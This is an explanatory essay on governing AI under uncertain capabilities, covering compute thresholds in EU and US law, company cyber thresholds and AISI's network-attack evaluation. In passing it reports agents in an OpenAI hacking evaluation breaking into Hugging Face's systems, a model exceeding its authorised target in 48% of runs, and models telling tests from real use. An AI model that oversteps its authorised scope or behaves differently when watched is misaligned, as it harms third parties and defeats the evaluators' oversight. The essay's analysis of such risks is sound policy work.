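# Judging AI governance rules when a system's capabilities are not known in advance

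## Why rules must be written before the capabilities are known

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and institutions that determine who may build and release AI systems, and on what conditions. Its hardest cases concern general-purpose systems, large models that write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly operate computers with little supervision. A company or legislature has to set the rules for these systems before a developer trains the next model, and testers discover only some of the model's capabilities after training. The people writing the rules therefore can't plan for known capabilities the way an engineer designs a bridge for a known load.

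### The parts of a governance protocol

A governance protocol is a set of rules with five parts. It specifies a quantity to measure in an AI system, a threshold at which the system must be treated differently, and the action to take at that threshold. It also specifies a re-evaluation trigger, which is the date, change or event that requires someone to measure again, and a decision-maker, the person or body with the authority to act on the result.

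AI companies often write the core of such rules as what they call if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives the standard example: if tests find that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, then the developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use in real time. This specifies the measurement, the threshold and the action, but not when to repeat the test or who decides, which companies handle differently. The chip-maker NVIDIA, for instance, scores its models from one to five and requires approval from a business unit leader at level four and from an independent committee at level five.

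An invented case is easier to follow from start to finish. Suppose that in January a developer adopts this protocol for a model it will finish training in March:

- Testers set the model loose on fifty simulated computer networks and count how many it breaks into without human help.
- If the count is 20 or more, the company may offer the model only to security firms that it has vetted.
- Testers repeat the count every six months, and also whenever the company gives the model a new tool or trains it further.
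- A safety committee of three decides, and the head of product cannot overrule it.

In March the model breaks into 12 networks in testing, and the company releases it to the public. In June engineers build a feature that lets the model run its own programs and keep notes over several days. Because this is a new tool, the testers repeat the count before release, and the model now breaks into 23 networks. The committee offers the new feature only to vetted security firms, and everyone else keeps the March version.

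Only the model's equipment changed between the 12 and the 23. Without the trigger, 12 would have stood as the official result until September. Without a named decision-maker, the product team might have shipped the feature before anyone acted on the 23. But the protocol's weak spot is the threshold of 20, which the company picked in January, before the model existed, by guessing how many simulated break-ins indicate real danger. If real danger begins at 10, the March release was a mistake even though everybody followed the protocol.

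In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only a select group of technology and cybersecurity companies access to its model Claude Mythos Preview, with a wider release of similar models to come later, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026).

### Who writes the protocols and who applies them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. They wrote many of the protocols now in use. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, mostly voluntarily. Evaluators test the models. One is METR, an American non-profit best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. Another is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models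 since 2023 and has had to keep writing harder tests as those abilities improved.

Governments made rules later. The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024, and a 2025 Code of Practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the expert review. In the United States, states have acted before the federal government. California passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes similar frameworks in New York and Illinois and a federal government still working on the same questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publishes voluntary risk-management guidance for developers.

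### Three kinds of ignorance

The people who write a protocol lack knowledge at three points in a model's life, and the reasons differ.

Before training, developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a new model will have. Training rewards a model for something simple, such as predicting the next word, and many skills help with that. For example, Anthropic did not explicitly train its recent model Mythos Preview to hack. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* attributes the model's hacking abilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic (2026) described its benchmark scores as a "striking leap" over those of the company's previous frontier model. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years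 earlier, the best available models could barely manage beginners' exercises. A rule that covered only models trained for offensive hacking would not have applied to Mythos Preview.

**At testing**, evaluators have access to the model but may still see too little of what it can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that evaluators may give a model less computation, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. This can create an elicitation gap, the difference between what a test draws out of a model and what a skilled, well-funded user could. Another problem is that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use.

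Mythos Preview is again an example. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored use inside the company, and that the long, networked runs it worried about had been hard to test in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights this admission and the 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before giving such models wider internal use. The example has limits, because nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and the problem was more what the model tended to do than what it was able to do, but a short test still cannot reveal behaviour that occurs only in long runs.

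Sometimes the right test does not exist until something has gone wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR published an independent investigation the following month. OpenAI then drew on the incident to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds in its products, did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Both figures come from OpenAI's own testing. Even if the 48% figure is accurate, nobody could have looked it up before the incident.

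After a model has passed its tests and been released, users and developers add abilities to it by connecting it to tools, letting it run for longer or training it further. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the software around a model can alone affect its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a standard test made up of puzzle-like games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran Astra in two harnesses, which are the software that feeds a model its inputs and manages its memory. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting and 17.5% at the low setting. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. With that harness,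 Astra scored 98.6% at the highest effort setting, and its best score was 99.9%.

The two sets of ARC Prize results show how a model could improve in customers' hands, because a customer could make the same sort of change six months after release. They don't record such an improvement, since ARC Prize published both sets at launch. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats the tools, settings and computing budget as part of the description of what an evaluator has tested. The June count in the invented case is a smaller example of the same point.

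ARC-AGI-3 scores also show how quickly capabilities can change. The best score at the benchmark's release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. Two newer models that spring scored 0.43% and 0.18%, as the blogger ddxgz noted in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By September the best score in the Standard harness was 62.7%, by Astra. Press coverage made the jump look larger by comparing Astra's 99.9% in a different harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected that comparison, including in TNW's own earlier coverage, to 62.7% against 7.8%, both in the Standard harness.

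That is a rise of some 62 percentage points in about six months. The invented protocol has testers repeat their count every six months, so the whole rise could fall between two scheduled tests. Puzzle games with fixed rules are very different from hacking or weapons work, so the rise shouldn't be used to estimate the rate of dangerous progress. But even well-placed people foresaw the result poorly, and that lesson does apply to dangerous capabilities. Before launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems might need substantially more moves than people do, even in the games the systems solved. With its provider's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

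### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting predicament for policymakers the evidence dilemma. Set out as an argument, it runs roughly like this:

1. The abilities of AI systems change faster than evidence about their effects accumulates.
2. A rule that rests on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, and once adopted it may be hard to remove.
3. As long as there is no rule, people remain exposed to harms that may be serious.
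4. So whoever chooses the date of a rule accepts the risk of a bad rule, the risk of unprevented harm, or some of each.

The best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years. Evidence about these systems also reaches lawmakers late. Part of that delay isn't scientific, because developers already know how their models did on internal tests and which safety problems came up in training, and outsiders mostly don't. A disclosure law can shorten that part. But evidence of what happens once a model is built into thousands of products comes from that use, so no law can produce it early.

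Entrenchment is most worrying for rules that are hard to amend. Companies organise themselves around a requirement, and a legislature that has dealt with a subject once may not return to it soon. Some already doubt thresholds based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because developers can now also raise performance by using more computation when the model runs. An outdated threshold does little damage if an agency can change it in a month, but one set in statute may remain in force for years after it stops being useful.

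Waiting to write a rule is riskier when nobody can undo the harm. A developer can withdraw a faulty feature from its own service, but it cannot recall a model whose trained parameters anyone has been free to download. The evidence is also stronger for some dangers than for others. By November 2026, Ziosi could describe once-hypothetical risks as documented, because models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice, not because they had found that the models would.

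The dilemma shows that delay and haste both have disadvantages, but it doesn't show which are greater in a given case. People who cite it to argue for regulating now, or for waiting, are also making an assumption about how large and how likely the harms are, and that assumption is what should be debated.

There are also options between acting fully and waiting. A legislature can pass a law mainly to produce evidence, which is how Ziosi understands California's SB 53. A company or a government can also commit today to an action that takes effect only if a measurement comes out high. Under the invented protocol, a developer whose models never reach 20 pays only for some testing, so acting too early costs little. This eases the dilemma but does not remove it. Whoever writes the protocol must still choose what to measure, and at what level to react, before seeing the model, so not knowing its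 capabilities now makes it hard to decide what the rule should contain rather than when to adopt it.

### Five questions to put to a protocol

A rule can miss a dangerous system by treating it as safe, or raise a false alarm by treating a safe system as dangerous. With a given test, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, so reducing both requires a better test. Lowering the invented threshold from 20 to 10 would have caught the March model, but it would also have caught any harmless model that is good at exercises and kept it from customers who had a use for it.

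A rule's delay is the time between a system becoming dangerous and somebody acting. In the invented case, the testers counted before the June feature was released. If the company had released it first and then taken three weeks to test, it would have reached the right decision after three weeks of exposure.

Developers may be able to game the rule. Carro and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. A developer that wants a low count could train its model to fail on those fifty networks in particular. It could also release the June feature in pieces, each too small to qualify as "a new tool". Ziosi and colleagues warn of this second tactic in classification schemes generally, because companies have a reason to manipulate the definitions to reduce their duties.

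One test of a rule is whether it can be corrected. Everyone may eventually agree that a threshold of 20 was wrong, and someone then needs the authority to change it before the next model arrives. But making correction easy also carries a risk, because a company that can tighten its threshold with a memo can loosen it the same way.

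## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

The invented protocol requires counting simulated break-ins, which nobody can do until the model exists. A legislature wants to know earlier which companies its law will cover, and it would rather not argue in court about whether fifty practice networks resemble real ones. Lawmakers in the EU and three American states therefore chose training compute as a proxy, an easily measured substitute for the quantity that matters. Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and write the totals as powers of ten, so a threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high as one of 10^25.

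A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins. For a standard language model, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data), and then by six. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives for leading models. The total is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The company knows months ahead that the model will exceed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not one of 10^26.

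According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the EU AI Act's preamble, developers must notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold. They can know this early because they set computing resources aside well before training. Similarly, California's SB 53 directs the state's technology department, which reviews the law's definitions every year, to favour simple ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

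Training compute also partly indicates a model's abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo and colleagues, describes "scaling laws", under which a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. Pistillo and colleagues reply that this kind of scoring often measures what matters, since a sum is either right or wrong.

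Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify in practice than in principle. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to check them.

### The lines in EU and US law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, page version from July 2026). A developer can contest this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify the label (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other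 criteria, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data set (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex XIII*).

The 10^25 compute threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof. The developer of a model above it must show that the model is not a systemic risk, while the Commission must show that a model below it is one. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office has limited resources and needs a clear way to decide which models to examine.

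The American threshold is ten times higher than the EU's and doesn't come with a right of rebuttal. It first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed that threshold at the time, and xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the order by then, but states kept the threshold.

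California's SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who trains one must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework and summarising assessments of catastrophic risk, apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

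The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same pair of numbers. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois duties begin in 2028. A federal bill that two House members introduced in July 2026 would displace parts of all three state laws, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

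Legislators added the revenue condition to spare small companies, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The sponsors raised it from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. A company with billions from investors but little revenue could train a model well above 10^26 FLOP and face only the lighter duties. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

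Even the compute figure depends on what a developer includes in it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard, and that published estimates typically cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. California's statute also includes later fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The EU also includes the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. A model that took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be below the American threshold by the usual published estimate, but above it by California's definition, which gives a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

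### How a fixed line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computation. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, an ability that costs C today will cost C / g^t after t years. To find when the cost has fallen to a tenth, set g^t equal to 10, which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g.

Once a developer can reach with 10^25 FLOP the capability that now takes 10^26, the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP will no longer cover the capability it was meant to cover.

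| Yearly factor g | Years until 10^26 becomes 10^25 | Cost after three years, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The range from 3 to 60 comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues that governments should keep the option of restraining AI development. He draws the range from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, a 2026 piece by Ho and a 2025 piece by Scher. The 6 and the 16 are values in between. In an older estimate that Pistillo and colleagues cite, better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months. That makes g about 2.5, which is below the range, and the tenfold fall takes about two and a half years.

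Estimates of the yearly rate of progress differ twentyfold, probably in part because estimators count different things as progress. Someone who includes better training data and learning from other models' outputs will get a higher figure than someone who counts only better algorithms.

The last column of the table covers three years, about the time from Biden's order to October 2026, and it gives a reason to doubt the top of the range. If g had been 60 throughout, an ability that would have needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would now need less than a fortieth of the compute that the GPT-3 models needed before they could do simple sums. A g of 60 may hold for a few abilities for a short time, but it is hard to believe as a steady rate for abilities in general. Even the bottom of the range is a problem for a fixed threshold. At g = 3, the compute needed for the same ability would already have dropped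 below both the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold also becomes outdated in the opposite direction, by covering models no longer regarded as frontier. Pistillo and colleagues cite research that found growth of four to five times a year between 2010 and May 2024. At 4.5 times a year, the largest run grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would soon be far below the frontier. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed this threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

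As a given ability takes less compute to reach, there is reason to lower the compute threshold, but the growing size of training runs is a reason to raise it. The right choice depends on the threshold's purpose. A government that wants to prevent unsupervised access to a known dangerous ability has to lower the threshold as the compute needed for that ability falls, and Barnett, who has a ban on large training runs in mind, says the threshold must come down. A government that wants early warning of abilities nobody has seen before cares mostly about the largest new models, and can let the threshold rise as they grow.

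The most detailed research proposal for maintaining the EU's threshold, by Erben and colleagues, takes the second course. It sets out a framework for defining, measuring and updating cumulative training compute under the AI Act. According to Ansari's hardware paper, they would raise the threshold to 10^26 and have it reviewed periodically. The Act lets the Commission change the number but contains no formula for doing so. The proposal would keep the list of presumed systemic-risk models short, but it would also free every model between 10^25 and 10^26 from the presumption. According to the table, models in that range will have abilities that require 10^26 today within about two years at the latest. The Commission could still designate such a model, but it would first have to notice it. The framework also covers only training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that Erben and colleagues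 leave the computation a model uses after training as an open problem.

### What the count leaves out

The ageing calculation assumes that training compute reflects most of what makes a model capable, however much capability a given amount of compute produces. But several sources of capability add little to the training compute total.

The largest factor that training compute leaves out is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they generally do better when allowed to write more. Training compute includes the reinforcement learning that teaches them to do this, but not the computation they later use to write those steps for customers. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games isolate the effect fairly well, because the low and highest effort settings ran the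 same trained model in the same harness. Any threshold based on training compute would therefore treat the two settings identically.

Ansari shows in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU Act nor the revoked American order addressed inference. The definitions in the state laws don't mention it either. He suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, the omission alone has a larger effect than several years of ageing at g = 3.

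Lawmakers couldn't fix a training compute threshold by adding a second threshold for inference compute. A model has one training total, but its inference compute depends on who is using it and for what. One customer may spend a few seconds of computation on a question, and another may leave the same model running for a week. Lawmakers chose compute because it is known when training starts, but an inference threshold would have to apply to a particular use of the model or to the highest setting a developer offers, and neither is known at that point.

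Training compute can also understate the capability of a distilled model. A developer distils a model by training a smaller one on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model inherits much of the larger one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. The smaller model's compute total omits the computation used to train the larger model, which is the source of much of its ability. The New York State Senate's original text addressed this by counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The amendments of March 2026 removed that clause and adopted California's wording. The EU's total includes a little of the missing computation because it counts the generation of synthetic data.

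The statutory totals include further training but give it too little weight. Pistillo and colleagues observe that fine-tuning and similar methods can add ability with far less computation than pre-training. A developer might improve a model from mediocre to good at programming while adding only one per cent to its total. An operation late in training can therefore add much more capability than an early one, and a total that counts them equally will understate the change.

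Many companies also start from a model that somebody else trained and add tools, memory and software that lets it work for days. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. This exclusion is reasonable because most such companies make harmless products. But the June feature in the invented case, which raised the count from 12 to 23, would have added nothing to anybody's training compute.

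### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known argument against these laws in 2024, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. It can be set out like this:

1. A compute threshold reduces harm only if the models above it are reliably more dangerous than the models below it.
2. The relationship between compute and danger is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and methods let smaller models match larger ones.
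3. Nobody can predict well which abilities appear at which scale, so there is no good evidence for any particular number.
4. Developers can also increase what a model does without more training, by optimising how it runs.
5. So compute thresholds, as governments have written them, will probably fail to reduce risk.

Ansari reads Hooker as claiming that more compute does not always bring more risk. Hooker still recommended using compute thresholds, but adjusting them as the field changes and combining compute with other indicators of risk.

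Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler took the other side the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but argue that this matters little if a regulator uses it only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and lead to tests of what it can do, and the results should inform the choice of safety measures. Pistillo and colleagues agree and add that the law needs a way to update the threshold. On this view, the opening premise is too demanding, because a filter can be useful even if most of the models it catches are harmless.

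Defenders also point out that if regulators dropped the compute filter and measured dangerous capabilities directly, they would have to test every new model. Transformer's 2024 opinion piece *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the cost of this testing would ruin start-ups and leave the field to the largest companies.

I think the filter reply succeeds against a good part of Hooker's argument, but it makes the rest more important.

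If a compute threshold flags a model that lacks the capabilities of concern, the result is one round of unnecessary testing. Missing a model that has them is much worse, because a model below the threshold never undergoes the tests.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year and ten of them are dangerous. Regulators test only the 30 models above a training compute threshold, which include nine of the dangerous ones. They run 21 unnecessary tests, avoid testing the other 170 models, and miss one dangerous model, which looks like a good tradeoff. Now suppose that distillation and more efficient training move four more of the dangerous models below the threshold. Regulators then test 26 models and miss half of the dangerous ones. They could not learn this from their test results, because they don't test models below the threshold.

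Hooker's objections are therefore strongest when they concern capable models below the compute threshold. Her point about unpredictable abilities is weaker. If nobody knows what abilities will appear at 10^26 FLOP, that is a reason to distrust the threshold, but it is also a reason to examine the largest models first, which is what Pistillo and colleagues use the threshold for.

The events of 2025 and 2026 have most strengthened the premise that ability can rise without further training. In January 2025, Caputo warned that laws based on the scale of pre-training would fit badly if reasoning at the time of use became the main source of progress. The Astra scores show a gap of 45 percentage points between two settings of one model. This gap doesn't refute the filter, because Astra is its developer's flagship, the kind of model that a compute threshold is meant to catch anyway. The case against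 the filter would be much stronger if extra inference lifted a model trained well below 10^26 FLOP to the level of the leading models on tests of hacking or weapons knowledge.

### Other places to draw the line

One alternative is to set the compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning compared fixed and relative thresholds in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26, both with 90% confidence. Their median forecast is that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number.

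A relative line does not address the fall in the compute needed to reach a given ability, though, and may make the problem worse. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the line is at 5 × 10^25 and a new model of 10^26 is covered. Once someone completes a run of 2 × 10^27, the line moves to 2 × 10^26, and an identical new model is not covered, even though it is no safer. Developers also get less advance notice of whether a planned model will be covered, because that now depends on the size of a competitor's run, which the competitor may keep secret.

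A fixed spending threshold corresponds to more compute as hardware gets cheaper. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The two conditions coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. If the price of computing then halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, and a model must exceed that amount to be covered. The spending threshold exempts small developers, but it also exempts increasingly large training runs, even as dangerous abilities become cheaper to develop.

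New York also began with a spending test. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a large developer was originally one that spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, but amendments replaced this test with one based on revenue. Revenue is easier to establish from a company's accounts, but is even less closely related to a model's capabilities. Transformer makes a similar criticism of user counts, which a regulator can measure only after release.

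A better argument for looking at companies is that some dangers don't come from any single model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to assess a developer's practices as a whole, including its security, its decision-making and the systems it uses only internally. A model can do harm without being released, and a developer with several models just under the compute threshold may need more attention than one with a single model just over it. Rules could use company size to choose which organisations to audit and training compute to choose which models to test. The state laws already combine the two, but their heavier duties apply only when a developer meets both conditions, so a developer that either measure misses is exempt from those duties.

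The remaining option is to measure a system's distance from the frontier by its ability instead of its training compute. Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The EU Act similarly defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and uses 10^25 FLOP only as a threshold for presuming that a model has them. Such a definition can't become outdated when training requires less compute, and it would include a distilled model or one that reasons at length if it performed well enough.

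The leap in ARC-AGI-3 scores took about half a year, so a category that reaches back a full year can contain systems with very little in common. Such a category also releases a model from scrutiny once its competitors have overtaken it, which makes sense only if defences have improved in the meantime. Maldonado proposes that Congress ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation for a regularly updated definition based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic harm. That definition would track the danger more closely than any count of operations, but it would require the contested capability tests that using compute was meant to avoid. Developers also could not be sure of their legal position until a model was finished.

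## Capability thresholds and what a test can show

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, like the 20 break-ins in the invented case, rather than on the compute used to train it. METR compared twelve company safety policies in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). A developer can calculate training compute in advance, but it has to test the model to find out whether it has an ability, and a model that fails the test may still have it.

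### How companies word the threshold for cyber offence

Anterola and colleagues collected the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds those of Amazon and the Emirati company G42. The table paraphrases these thresholds, except for the words in quotation marks.

| Company and document | What crosses the threshold | What the wording describes |
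|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025), "High" | The model automates whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, same document, "Critical" | Without human help, the model builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | What the model can do |
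| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The harm that follows |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | The model enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow | What a person can do with the model |
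| G42, Frontier AI Safety Framework | The model automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage | An ability, qualified by possible harm |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | |

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.2 by April 2026. Anterola and colleagues quote that version for biological weapons but version 3.0 for cyber offence. Their statement that Anthropic has no cyber threshold needs qualifying, because the company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework sorts cyber risks into tiers, though without explicitly tying them to thresholds.

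OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which defines cyber offence by its consequences, as the risk of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them easier for malicious actors to carry out. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023. The table therefore quotes the High and Critical wording that OpenAI was about to replace.

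A tester can apply OpenAI's capability wording by studying the model alone. Applying Google DeepMind's wording also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model, how much more often they would succeed, and what their victims would lose, all compared with a world without generative AI. The same model can count as High at OpenAI and stay under Google DeepMind's threshold, for example because only vetted customers have access to it. Google DeepMind's wording covers the harm that the rule exists to prevent, but it gives a company that dislikes the result many more estimates to dispute. Anterola and colleagues try to translate between the two kinds of wording by modeling expected harm.

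Amazon's wording falls between these two, but it changes between the policy and the test. The framework refers to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes the threshold as enabling "a non-expert". A model might turn a computer security student into a competent attacker and still do little for a complete beginner, so whether it meets the threshold could depend on which wording is used.

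*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon for setting no numerical threshold. One way to get a number is an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts an attack with the model's help and a similar group attempts the same attack without it.

The criticism applies to every wording in the table, because none includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a computing budget. For instance, it is unclear whether a model "automates" an attack if it succeeds twice in ten attempts.

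In April 2026 the difference in wording had practical consequences. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a Trusted Access programme for its cyber abilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on hacking tests, but Anterola and colleagues point out that this did not trigger any part of Anthropic's scaling policy. Anthropic restricted access to the model at its own discretion, so the public was not necessarily worse protected, but outsiders had no published threshold to check the decision against.

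### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best public evidence about these thresholds comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in one system to find a hidden piece of text. These exercises test skills in isolation, but a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

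AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The table combines AISI's figures with those that Anterola and colleagues collected. The last column counts only the attempts in which AISI let a model read and write up to 100 million tokens.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full takeovers | Attempts with up to 100 million tokens |
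|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.7 (at 10 million tokens) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | about 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 or 3 | 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 22 | 3 | 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | – | 6 | 10 |

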